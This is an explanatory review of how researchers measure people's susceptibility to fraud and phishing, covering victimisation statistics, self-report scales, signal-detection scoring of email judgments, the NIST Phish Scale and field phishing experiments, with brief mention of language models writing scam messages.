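# Measuring how well AI-generated fraud persuades people, and how susceptible people are to it

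## What does it mean to be susceptible to fraud?

Fraud is deceiving someone to get money, or information that leads to money. For example, a caller may pose as a tax official and demand immediate payment, or an email that looks like a bank's may lead to a copy of the bank's login page. Susceptibility to fraud is how likely a person is to do what such a message asks once it reaches them. Psychologists and security researchers measure it with questionnaires, tests in which people sort honest messages from fraudulent ones, and staged scams, which are harmless imitations run on people who do not know they are being tested. Until recently, people wrote the deceptive text in all of these. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write it and also carry on the conversation that follows, so researchers have had to adapt their tests to measure how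 well machine-written fraud persuades people.

Much of this literature uses "scam" and "fraud" interchangeably, including the 2026 review by Yaniv Hanoch, Stacey Wood and colleagues in *Psychological Science in the Public Interest*. The publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, reports in its account of the review, *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms*, that scams make up 40% of reported crime in the United Kingdom and that about half of the world's population encounters a scam attempt at least once a week. Most of these attempts fail, and the stage at which they fail matters for measurement.

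### From contact to loss

A message has to reach a person. The person has to reply, or engage in some other way, and then do what the fraudster wants. Finally the money has to leave the account. Write P for probability and read the vertical bar as "given that". The chance of losing money to a particular scam is then

P(loss) = P(contact) × P(reply | contact) × P(compliance | reply) × P(loss | compliance)

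P(contact) reflects exposure, meaning how often and through which channels fraudulent messages reach a person. Compliance means doing what the message asks, such as sending money, typing in a password or installing an app. Susceptibility is P(compliance | contact), which equals the chance that a contacted person replies multiplied by the chance that a reply leads to compliance. Victimisation is a loss of money or information, whether or not the person noticed or reported it. In phishing, where an email imitates a trusted sender to get a click or a password, a single click may be both reply and compliance, while in a romance scam the two can be months apart.

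Two invented groups of 1,000 people, followed for a year, show why the factors need separating.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted | 800 | 200 |
| Replied | 200 | 100 |
| Complied | 40 | 40 |
| Lost money | 20 | 20 |
| Victimisation (lost money ÷ 1,000) | 2% | 2% |
| Susceptibility (complied ÷ contacted) | 5% | 20% |

A survey of losses alone would show no difference between the groups, but a member of group B who receives a fraudulent message is four times as likely to comply as a member of group A who receives one. Group B has few victims only because fraudsters seldom contact it. If they contacted it as often as they contact group A, the number of victims in group B would rise from 20 to 80.

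People usually receive many fraudulent messages in a year, so their risk depends on both the number of messages and the chance that each one succeeds. If each message has a chance s of success, and one message does not affect the next, the chance of complying at least once in n messages is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. This is about 40% for fifty messages at 1% each or ten messages at 5% each. Independence is a simplification, since someone who has just seen through one fake parcel notice is probably harder to fool with another.

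There are few real figures for the chain. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. It found that 47% had not engaged with the fraudster, 30% had engaged without losing money, and 23% had lost money. So 53% engaged, and about 43% of those lost money. The survey also covered the last factor in the chain. A fifth of those who engaged said that an outside party, such as a bank teller, had tried to intervene, and about half of that fifth kept their money.

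Of the people fraudsters contacted by telephone, 39% engaged and 11% lost money, compared with 91% and 53% on social media. This doesn't necessarily mean that people are less guarded on social media, because everyone in the sample had filed a report. People who hang up on a fake tax inspector know they have something to report, but people who scroll past a fake shop's advertisement usually don't, so the sample probably omits most of the failed attempts on social media. The median loss was $600, compared with $152 in the Bureau's general figures for 2018, so people with large losses also seem to have been more likely to answer the survey.

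A survey of the general population avoids some of this. *Integrating Individual Factors to Construct Recognition Models of Consumer Fraud Victimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a 2015 Chinese household survey of 36,202 respondents. Respondents reported first whether their household had encountered any fraud in the past year, and then whether it had lost money. Of the households, 58.6% had encountered fraud, and 6.05% of those had lost money, roughly a quarter of the rate among people who reported to the Better Business Bureau.

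Xu and colleagues also tried to predict each step, exposure and victimisation, from up to 150 facts about the respondents, most of them demographic or financial. They scored the predictions by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The exposure model scored 0.675 and the victimisation model only 0.577. Households that had encountered fraud were richer than those that had not, but among those that had encountered it, wealth made no significant difference to who lost money. Facts of this kind are therefore somewhat useful for predicting who encounters fraud but barely predict who loses money. Predicting who loses money requires measuring how people respond to the messages themselves.

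### Why complaints cannot measure susceptibility

The most visible numbers on fraud come from complaints. Consumers filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025 with the database of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and reported losses of $15.9 billion, according to the FTC's statement to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). It also cites a finding that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a Better Business Bureau or a government body. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, uses a rate of 14% for reports to law enforcement, from a 2017 national survey. The Association for Psychological Science estimates that close to 90% of cases go unreported.

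Estimates that account for unreported fraud depend heavily on the method used. The FTC estimated that losses in 2024, reported at over $12 billion, could have been as high as $195.9 billion. ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says* gives reported losses of $2.4 billion for people aged 60 and over, and estimates of their total losses from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. Worldwide totals deserve still more caution. The Association for Psychological Science gives a figure of more than $5 trillion a year, which is hard to reconcile with even the FTC's highest estimate for the United States, since the country produces about a quarter of the world's economic output.

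Under-reporting distorts comparisons between groups mainly when the groups report at different rates. If two groups each contain 1,000 victims, but 5% of one group and 14% of the other complain, the statistics will show 50 victims in the first and 140 in the second. Rates may well differ, because reporting means admitting to having been fooled, and some people find that harder than others. In DeLiema and colleagues' survey, even among people who had lost money, 36% agreed that fraud victims are gullible.

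Other victims never learn that they were defrauded. A donor to an invented charity may believe in it for years and honestly answer "no" when a survey asks about fraud. *Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 934 people whom law enforcement had already identified as victims of mass-marketing scams, and compared the incidents they reported with the mail fraud that US postal inspectors had observed. Buying lottery tickets and being willing to take financial risks were associated with more incidents on both measures. Loneliness was associated only with more self-reported incidents, while being female and having less social contact were associated only with more observed incidents. The two records covered different ranges of fraud, which may explain part of the difference, but a researcher who relied on self-reports alone would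 have identified different risk factors.

Susceptibility is the share of people reached by a fraudulent message who fall for it. Complaints also don't show how many people a message reached, because people don't report most of the messages they delete.

### Are older people the most frequent victims?

Complaint figures do not support the common assumption that older people are more susceptible to fraud. Fletcher (2025), in *FTC Data Insights*, used reports made in 2024 to show that adults aged 18 to 59 are more likely than people aged 60 and over to report losing money to fraud. The gap is widest for online shopping, investment and job scams. The median loss, however, rises with age. Shang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, reviewed 21 studies and found no evidence that older adults are over-represented among victims of online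 fraud, even though most of the research is about why they are easy targets.

Dollar totals give a different impression. AARP, the American association for older people, reports that people aged 50 and over lost $4.3 billion to fraud in 2025, while younger adults lost $2.3 billion. Together, these losses are well under half of the $15.9 billion, presumably because many reports give no age. A few very large losses also strongly affect any total, and the FTC noted in December 2025 a big increase in older adults reporting losses above $100,000. These figures don't show how often older people fall victim.

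*The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, a study of known victims, cites evidence on the other side. In records of how fraud victims responded to solicitations over 20 years, repeat victimisation rose with age. In an experiment where an automated system answered fraudsters under various invented identities, the fraudsters preferred to deal with an older widow.

Separating exposure from susceptibility resolves much of the conflict. In the Chinese survey, younger people met fraud more often, but among those who had met it, the ones who lost money were older on average. Both differences are tiny, with age accounting for about 1% of the variation in exposure and 0.2% of the variation in loss. The difference in loss may also be partly an artifact of reporting, because people who fail to recognise an attempt will not report having met one. In the American complaints, older adults file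 more reports about attempts that failed, as DeLiema and colleagues pointed out in 2019. This lowers the share of their reports that involve a loss, even if they resist fraud no better than anyone else. The general claim that older people are the most frequent victims therefore lacks support, and complaint data cannot be used to determine whether they are more likely to comply with a given message.

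### Believing and acting

Helen Jones, John Towse and Nicholas Race sorted the reasons one person complies with a message that another deletes into three groups: how persuasive the message is, how the recipient processes it, and what the recipient is like. *Email fraud* (Jones, Towse and colleagues, 2019) sets out these groups again and reports an experiment with an example of each. In the experiment, 224 students and staff judged 36 emails, half of them phishing. Most answers were wrong for three of the phishing emails, which used the names of FedEx, Amazon and PayPal. Participants who had only five minutes for the whole set did worse than those who took their time. People who did better on a short puzzle test, which rewards resisting the first answer that comes to mind, also judged the emails better. The correlation was 0.26, so puzzle scores account for about 7% of the variation in how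 well people judged the emails.

A person's susceptibility therefore varies with the message and the time of day. Researchers also need different experiments to study the three parts. To find out who is at risk, they give different people the same message and compare the responses. They measure how persuasive an AI system's messages are by giving different versions to comparable groups.

Judging an email is different from doing what it asks. A fraudster gains nothing from a false belief until the victim acts on it, and people can act despite their suspicions. One respondent told DeLiema and colleagues, "I suspected it was a scam very early on", and then described ignoring the instinct. Someone else may fully believe a fake bank warning but do nothing because they have no account at that bank.

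Definitions of susceptibility often combine misjudging a scam with complying with it. *When awareness is not enough*, a 2026 study of Chinese university students, defines online fraud susceptibility as a tendency to do both. Other researchers record them separately. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018) built a 40-item task in which participants rate how malicious each email seems and choose whether to keep it, bin it or look into it further. These choices are still stated intentions. Seeing what people actually do takes a staged scam, such as the telephone approach to older adults in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*. Opening an email carries some risk, clicking its link carries more, and entering personal details on the linked page carries more still, so a scam's "success rate" means little unless the reader knows which of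 these actions the researchers counted.

### Test scripts and language models

A test script is a deceptive message or dialogue with a scoring rule. Every participant receives the same text, so differences in the results have to come from the participants or their circumstances.

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Given a pretext, a request and a channel, it can write a new message for each participant and respond to their replies. Two participants in the same study may therefore have faced quite different attempts to deceive them, and differences in the messages may explain why they acted differently.

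Every such test, scripted or not, has to meet two standards. The first is validity, which is how far the evidence supports the meaning given to a score. A phishing quiz is a valid measure of susceptibility only if people who do badly on it also comply more often with fraudulent messages in ordinary life.

Reliability is the degree to which a score would stay the same if the test used different items or raters, or were given on another day. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, a questionnaire might give a person the same score every month but measure only how careful that person likes to think they are.

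## Can a questionnaire show who would fall for a scam?

The simplest way to measure susceptibility is to ask people about themselves. In a self-report scale, respondents mark how much they agree with statements, and researchers convert the answers to numbers and add or average them. To build a scale, researchers collect more statements than they need from interviews with victims, earlier scales or theories of persuasion. They test these on a sample of people and drop the ones that respondents misunderstand or that don't fit with the rest.

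### The Susceptibility to Scams scale

Studies of ageing often use the Susceptibility to Scams scale, which has only five statements. The statements come from AARP's educational material and the "risk meter" of the American stockbroking regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to the FINRA Foundation's *Financial Fragility Research Brief*.

*Susceptibility to Scams in Older Black and White Adults* (Han, Barnes and colleagues, 2021) lists the five statements and explains the scoring. Respondents rate each one from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Agreeing that con artists often target older people shows awareness of scams, so a low number already means low susceptibility. Agreeing that one usually listens to telemarketers suggests the opposite, so researchers reverse that answer by subtracting it from 8. They do the same with the two other statements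 about phone calls, then average all five scores.

| Statement, in short | Answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| I feel I have to answer the phone, even to unknown callers | 2 (agree) | 6 |
| I find it hard to end a call, even from a telemarketer | 6 (disagree) | 2 |
| Things that sound too good to be true usually are | 2 (agree) | 2 |
| Con artists often target people over 65 | 1 (strongly agree) | 1 |
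| I usually listen to telemarketers | 5 (slightly disagree) | 3 |
| **Score (average)** | | **2.8** |

Higher scores on the scale are associated with greater age, weaker cognition, lower well-being, less knowledge of finance and health, and later Alzheimer's disease. *Adverse Impacts of Declining Financial and Health Literacy in Old Age* (Yu, Boyle and Mottola, 2020) also linked higher scores to a faster loss of financial and health knowledge. Rapaport's Reuters Health report on a study of 935 older people said that "victims of financial scams" may be more likely to develop dementia, but the scale has no question about losing money. We would expect all these associations if the scale measures susceptibility, but also if it mainly measures cognitive ageing. In 2021, Han and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how well it predicts victimisation.

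In their own comparison, one statement accounts for nearly all of the gap between two groups. They matched 296 Black and 296 White older adults on age, education, sex and cognition, and found average scores of 2.39 and 2.62. After adjustment, the gap was as large as the one between people 16 years apart in age. On the statement about feeling obliged to answer the phone, the averages were 3.49 and 4.68. Because the score is an average of five statements, that difference contributes 0.24 to a total gap of 0.23, and the differences on the other four roughly cancel out. People who answer every call will speak to more fraudsters but may still refuse every request, so the two groups may not differ in how often they comply.

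### Cronbach's alpha

Averaging the answers makes most sense if the statements all measure the same thing. Researchers usually check this with Cronbach's alpha, which depends on how strongly the answers rise and fall together from person to person. For k statements,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances ÷ variance of the total score)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If answers to different statements are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the statements' variances, and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one statement also score high on the others, the totals spread out much further and alpha approaches 1. Suppose four people answer three statements, and a researcher then replaces the third statement.

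| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Total | Replacement for 3 | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Carla | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 | 1 | 9 |
| Dev | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 4 | 14 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 20.5 | 2.5 | 10.5 |

With the original statements, alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 7.5/20.5), or 0.95. With the replacement, it is 1.5 × (1 − 7.5/10.5), or 0.43. Researchers commonly want at least 0.7.

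In *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability*, Ueno, Daiku and colleagues (2021) describe a Japanese scale of nine statements, each scored from 0 to 3 and simple enough for people with some cognitive decline. The statements cover habits, such as picking up the phone at once, and feelings, such as pleasure at praise or fear of a stranger's harsh tone. In a sample of 101 older adults, the scale's internal consistency was low (alpha = 0.34), but alpha rose to 0.72 after the researchers dropped three statements.

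The three statements were about picking up the phone at once, refusing to listen to unknown visitors (scored in reverse), and being confident of never falling for a scam. A year later, *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* (Ueno, Arakawa and colleagues, 2022) compared responses to all nine statements from 56 people who had reported a fraud to the police and 99 people who had never been victims. The groups differed significantly only on the same three statements. On the other six, the victims' average scores add up to 4.7 points and the non-victims' to 4.8.

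Dropping statements to raise alpha had therefore removed the ones that best separated victims from non-victims. This can easily happen because alpha only measures whether people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. Picking up every call and enjoying flattery may each increase the risk of fraud even if they seldom occur in the same person. However, the comparison has a serious weakness because the victims filled in the scale after the fraud and had to recall how they would have answered before it. People who have just lost money to a caller may well remember themselves as quicker to answer the phone than they were.

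### Measuring persuadability

Alpha also rises with the number of statements, so a high value may only mean that a questionnaire is long. *We will make you like our research* (Modic, Anderson and Palomäki, 2018) presents the second Susceptibility to Persuasion scale (StP-II), which has 54 statements in ten subscales covering traits such as self-control, sensation seeking, the need to be consistent and openness to social influence. The scale is based on the idea that scams resemble marketing offers, so traits that make people easy to sell to should also make them easy to defraud.

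Alpha for the whole scale was 0.95 among paid online workers, most of them from India and the United States, and 0.82 among 6,609 volunteers from a BBC website. These figures imply that the average correlation between two statements was about 0.25 in the first group and only 0.08 in the second. Five statements with an average correlation of 0.08 would have an alpha of 0.30. Low correlations are acceptable in a scale meant to cover ten different traits, but they make a single total hard to interpret.

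The volunteers also reported which of ten kinds of scam they had encountered in the past three years, how believable these had seemed, and whether they had responded or lost anything. The total score had a correlation of 0.25 with believability, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation. At the 5% significance level, eight of the ten subscales helped to predict whether someone had found any of the scams believable, five predicted whether they had responded, and only one, the need for uniqueness, predicted whether they had lost anything. The analysis of losses controlled for believing and responding, which left less for the traits to explain. Even so, the scale seems better at predicting who finds a scam credible than who loses anything to one. All of these outcomes relied on the respondents' memories.

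### Asking relatives, or presenting scenarios

A questionnaire can avoid relying on self-judgment by asking someone else about the person. In the Social Vulnerability Scale, a relative or friend rates how often an older person has been subject to fraud, exploitation and deception, from 0 (never) to 4 (always). *Practical judgment in aging* (Sergeyev, Heller-Wight and colleagues, 2026) used the scale with 93 older adults, whose informants had known them for 42 years on average. The ratings correlated at 0.67 with the same informants' opinion of the person's everyday judgment, but at only −0.10, which was not significant, with the person's own score on a test of judgment. Much of the stronger correlation may therefore reflect the informant's general opinion of the person.

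The researchers got better results with a plainer question, which asked informants whether the person had fallen for a scam, or come close, since the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. People with better test scores had done so less often. But informants can only report scams they know about, and many victims hide their losses.

Oddly, people with better judgment in this study scored as *more* susceptible on the five-item scale. The average score was also 25 out of 35, or 5 per statement, about twice what Han and colleagues found. An error in the reverse coding could explain both findings, although the paper describes the usual procedure.

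Researchers can also describe a scam and ask people how credible they find it. In *Vulnerability to Financial Scams Among Older Adults* (2020), Beach, Czaja and colleagues asked people aged 60 and over to rate the credibility of six scenarios from 1 to 10, including a sweepstake, an investment opportunity and a Medicare phishing attempt. A rating of 1 counts as 0 points, 2 to 4 as 1 point, and 5 to 10 as 2 points, so totals range from 0 to 12. Among roughly the first 500 participants, those with higher totals tended to have poorer memory and reasoning, do worse on a web banking test, and be lonelier and more impulsive.

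The point system discards a lot of information. Someone who rates every scenario 5 gets the same 12 points as someone who rates every one 10, and rating them all 2 is enough for half the maximum. All six scenarios are also fraudulent, so a person who distrusts everything gets a perfect score. The Assessment of Situational Judgment addresses this by mixing legitimate offers with real scams from Florida, according to the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine's *Miller School Researchers Create Tool to Measure Susceptibility to Financial Scams*. Researchers can then measure people's ability to tell the two apart (d′) separately from their general suspicion.

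### Do the scores predict later fraud?

Questionnaires are inexpensive and don't require deceiving anyone, and a few statements fit easily into surveys that already follow thousands of people for years. In such surveys, researchers can record scores first and see later who becomes a victim, which avoids relying on recalled answers.

Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, tested whether the six-item Perceived Financial Vulnerability Scale could predict fraud. The scale measures how aware people are of their finances and how financially vulnerable they feel. It was part of a large American survey of older adults in 2018. In 2022, 304 of the respondents answered a question about fraud, and 19 said they had been victims since 2018. Each additional point on the scale, which runs from 6 to 18, multiplied the odds of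 fraud by 1.62. Age, sex, race, education and income did not predict fraud.

| Score in 2018 | People | Reported fraud in 2022 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (6–7) | 103 | 2 | 1.9% |
| Medium (8–9) | 105 | 5 | 4.8% |
| High (10–17) | 96 | 12 | 12.5% |

The area under the curve was 0.70, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. That makes the questionnaire useful for comparing groups but much less useful for picking out individuals. A bank that warned everyone in the high group would reach 12 of the 19 victims, along with 84 people who reported no fraud. The estimates are also rough because there were so few victims, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.25 to 2.15.

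Alpha was only 0.56, which again shows that a scale can predict something even when answers to its statements don't agree closely. It is less clear what this scale predicts, because the survey question did not separate successful frauds from failed attempts, and the researchers did not know how many fraudsters had contacted each person. High scorers may have been more exposed to fraud or more susceptible to it. Telling these apart requires sending everyone the same approach, as *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* did.

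### Overconfidence and outdated questions

The most basic objection to self-report is that people don't know how they would behave. *Spot the Scam* (Alberts, Espiritu and Castel, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that people of all ages are generally overconfident about detecting phishing. In one of the experiments, participants' confidence matched their accuracy on legitimate emails but exceeded it on fraudulent ones. Someone who wrongly believes they see through every scam will tend to give answers that produce a low susceptibility score.

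The Japanese scale tries to use this by counting confidence as a sign of vulnerability. The victims rated their earlier confidence at 2.20 out of 3, compared with 1.37 among non-victims. But people who are good at spotting scams also have reason to be confident. In a Japanese police survey cited by Ueno and colleagues, 95.2% of the victims of a common telephone fraud had thought they would never fall for it, as had 85.1% of people who were targeted but not deceived. Researchers have to compare a person's confidence with their performance to identify overconfidence.

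Self-report may be even less accurate among people with cognitive decline. In the 2021 study, participants with cognitive decline scored no higher overall than the others, and within that group, those with better cognition reported more vulnerability. Ueno and colleagues suggest that people with more severe decline may not understand a scam well enough to fall for it. They may also be less aware of their own difficulties, and the questionnaire cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

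Careless answers are another problem, especially online. *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud* describes a 2025 survey at a university in Chongqing in which 608 respondents said they had been victims of telecommunications fraud. The researchers excluded 199 of them, about a third, for failing attention checks.

Statements about habits also go out of date as fraudsters change their methods. Three of the five statements in the Susceptibility to Scams scale are about phone calls, and Han and colleagues trace part of its content to a 1999 AARP publication. One informant in Sergeyev and colleagues' study described a woman who had bought bitcoin through a relative's hijacked Facebook account, and a question about telemarketers probably wouldn't reveal that risk. Scales built on broader traits should go out of date more slowly. The scale in *When awareness is not enough* has 25 items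 on matters such as financial risk-taking and social influence, but the researchers still had to reword items about income and investment for students.

None of the five American statements, the nine Japanese ones or Beach and colleagues' six scenarios involves a cloned voice or a chatbot. Researchers could easily add a scenario about either, but participants would still be judging a short description, while a fraudster's chatbot can respond to each doubt as the victim raises it.

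## How well do people tell fraudulent messages from honest ones?

Researchers can show people complete messages, rather than descriptions of scams, and ask which are fraudulent. The Short Phishing Email Suspicion Test (S-PEST) consists of 20 phishing emails and 20 safe ones, and participants know that the set contains both. They see the emails one at a time in random order, with up to two minutes for each, and rate them from 1 (definitely safe) to 4 (definitely suspicious). The test takes about ten minutes. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024) compared people's test scores with how they handled fake phishing emails in their own inboxes.

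### Separating skill from suspicion

A rating of 3 or 4 counts as a hit for a phishing email and as a false alarm for a safe one. If only hits counted, people who distrust everything would score well.

Signal detection theory separates skill from general suspicion. Psychologists also use it to study whether people notice an unexpected object, as in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, or trust a face, as in *Perception of facial trustworthiness in mild cognitive impairment*, and it works equally well for recordings of real and AI-generated voices. Applied to email, the theory assumes that every message arouses some amount of suspicion. Phishing emails arouse more on average, but the amounts vary and the two ranges overlap. A reader calls an email suspicious when the feeling passes a certain threshold. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve for each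 kind of email, and both curves have the same spread. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.25) = −0.67, z(0.5) = 0, z(0.75) = 0.67 and z(0.9) = 1.28. People who cannot tell the two kinds apart call equal shares of both suspicious, which gives a d′ of 0. The position of the threshold gives the response bias:

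c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means the person leans towards calling emails safe, and a negative c means they lean towards calling them suspicious. Suppose Erin and Farid both take the test.

| | Erin | Farid |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails called suspicious (hits) | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Safe emails called suspicious (false alarms) | 5 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Correct answers | 30 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
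| z(hit rate) | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −0.67 | 0 |
| d′ | 1.35 | 1.28 |
| c | 0 | −0.64 |

Farid catches three more phishing emails than Erin but is no better at telling phishing from honest emails. He suspects more emails overall, including half of the honest ones. The results don't show that Erin is better either, because with only 20 emails of each kind, each d′ has a standard error of more than 0.4. A single extra hit would have raised Erin's d′ by 0.17.

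Some researchers equate susceptibility with a low d′, as *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility* does. By that measure, Farid is slightly more susceptible than Erin, although he misses 2 phishing emails and she misses 5. If they acted on their judgments, a fraudster would succeed more often with Erin. How likely someone is to comply with a fraudulent message depends on their threshold as well as their skill, so a study of susceptibility should report both d′ and c, or at least both rates.

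In an inbox with 10 phishing emails and 990 honest ones, Farid's caution would lead him to flag 9 of the phishing emails and 495 of the honest ones. Erin would flag 7 or 8 phishing emails and about 248 honest ones. Few people could tolerate either number of false alarms, and people can adjust their thresholds to the consequences of each kind of mistake. They may therefore have a different c at home than in a test where half the emails are phishing and they have been warned to expect it.

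d′ can't be calculated from a perfect hit rate, because z(1) is infinite. Researchers commonly add 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of emails, so that 20 hits out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%. The S-PEST scoring also ignores the difference between "possibly suspicious" and "definitely suspicious". An alternative measure is the area under the curve, which is the chance that a person rates a random phishing email as more suspicious than a random safe one. *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart*, a study of belief in conspiracies, uses this measure instead of d′ because it draws on the whole rating scale and does not assume bell curves.

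### What makes an email hard to judge

A person's d′ also depends on how hard the emails are to classify. Almost everyone would do well on crude fakes, so a score means little without some idea of the emails' difficulty.

Kleitman and colleagues counted the mistakes people made on each email and looked for what the most difficult ones had in common, a method they call item profiling. They gave 150 psychology students 20 phishing and 20 genuine emails, then profiled the phishing emails that deceived the most students and the genuine ones that students most often misjudged. For a genuine email, only binning it counted as an error. Students who fell for some phishing emails tended to fall for others, and students who binned some genuine emails tended to bin others, but the two tendencies were distinct.

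Testing people with many emails also helps to separate the effect of a person's traits from the effect of a particular email. Kleitman and colleagues cite one earlier study that linked openness to experience with better phishing detection and another that linked it with worse detection. They attribute such conflicts partly to the common practice of testing people with a single phishing email. In their own study, students' characteristics accounted for about 54% of the variation in phishing susceptibility. However, these characteristics included how malicious the students had rated the emails, which is close to the judgment the researchers were trying to explain.

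Language models make it easier to produce large sets of comparable emails. For *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT 5.2 to write pairs of emails, one phishing and one legitimate, for an invented company. The emails in each pair dealt with the same situation, such as a payroll adjustment, in a similar tone. The researchers reviewed and edited every pair, then gave 30 online participants a short course on phishing and asked them to judge the emails.

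Participants recognised 74.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the legitimate ones. The pooled rates give a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of about 0.3, so even right after training, people leaned towards calling emails safe. These figures cover 146 emails. The researchers excluded another 23 because their signals contradicted each other or because the sender and link looked plausible enough to cast doubt on the label. Real fraud can be just as ambiguous, so the remaining emails may be easier to judge than those in an actual inbox.

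The study also counted six possible warning signs in each email: a link, an attachment, a generic greeting, urgent language, an outside sender and a request for personal information. Each additional sign raised the odds that participants would call an email phishing by about 46%, whether or not it was phishing. Some signs are much more informative than others. Urgent language appeared in 62% of the phishing emails and 10% of the legitimate ones, while links appeared in 67% and 52% respectively. Someone who treats every link as a warning will therefore become more suspicious but not much better at telling the emails apart.

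### The NIST Phish Scale

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and count the clicks. Click rates vary widely. In a presentation of its research, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) showed rates from 3.2% to 49.3%. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* describes an eight-month trial that sent ten different phishing emails to more than 19,500 health workers. Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short* gives failure rates for this trial of 1.8% for an email about an Outlook password and 30.8% for one about holiday policy. An employer that sent the first email one year and the second the next might wrongly conclude that its staff had become far more careless.

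The NIST Phish Scale rates how difficult an email is to recognise as phishing, without testing anyone. The rater first counts cues in the email, using a list of 23 in five groups: errors, technical signs such as a disguised link, visual presentation, language and content, and common tactics such as a limited-time offer (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023, *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*). Every instance counts, so three spelling mistakes are three cues.

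The rater then scores how well the email's story fits its recipients, which the guide calls premise alignment. The rater gives 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 points to each of five elements: whether the email imitates a workplace process, whether it is relevant to the recipients' work, whether it fits current events, whether ignoring it seems risky, and how much training or warning the recipients have had.

Premise alignment = (sum of elements 1 to 4) − element 5

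The score ranges from −8 to 32. A score of up to 10 is weak, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong. A table combines this rating with the number of cues.

| | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few cues (1–8)** | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| **Some cues (9–14)** | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
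| **Many cues (15 or more)** | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

A fake email about an overdue invoice might contain seven cues. For an accounts department, a rater might give it 6, 8, 2 and 6 points and subtract 4 for training, for a total of 18, which makes the email very difficult. For a design team, the points might be 2, 0, 2 and 4, again minus 4, for a total of 4, which makes it moderately difficult. Researchers therefore can't assume that an email's difficulty rating for one group holds for another.

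On this scale, imitating a business process makes an email count as easier to detect, because it is on the list of cues, but also as harder, because it raises premise alignment. A threat can have both effects too. The points for alignment also depend on the rater's judgment, so Dawkins and Jacobs recommend that someone who knows the recipients' work rate the emails, and do so consistently.

Some evidence links the ratings to behaviour. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, used the scale in a study of 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm. An early poster from the same project, covering about 4,000 employees, reports that emails with higher difficulty ratings drew more clicks.

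### From the laboratory to the inbox

People may not act on their judgments. In *SoK*, a review of 45 studies of phishing susceptibility, Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2022) point out that participants asked to sort fraudulent emails from honest ones may be unusually cautious because they know they are in a study, or unusually careless because nothing is at stake. These sorting tests use about 40 emails on average, far more than most field experiments can send to one person.

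Gavett, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Phishing suspiciousness in older and younger adults*, found that most people who reported suspicion had still logged in to a fake website. They asked 193 people to visit and log in to four websites, two of them fakes with visibly wrong addresses. Afterwards, 68 people said they had noticed something suspicious about at least one site, but only 12 had declined to log in to the fakes, so at least 56 of the 68 had entered a password. Some may have become suspicious only when the researchers asked, and others may have assumed that a university laboratory was safe. A third of the participants said they would have behaved differently at home.

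Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tested how people respond to phishing in their personal inboxes rather than in a laboratory. They recruited 182 adults aged 18 to 90 in Florida for what they described as a study of how well people "understand themselves and others". For 30 days, each person received two fake phishing emails a day, drawn from 120 that the researchers had written. Each email used the recipient's first name and a persuasion technique, such as authority or scarcity, and linked to a page that asked for information such as a phone number. Participants then took the S-PEST in the laboratory, and only afterwards learned that the researchers had sent the emails. All of them allowed the researchers to use their data.

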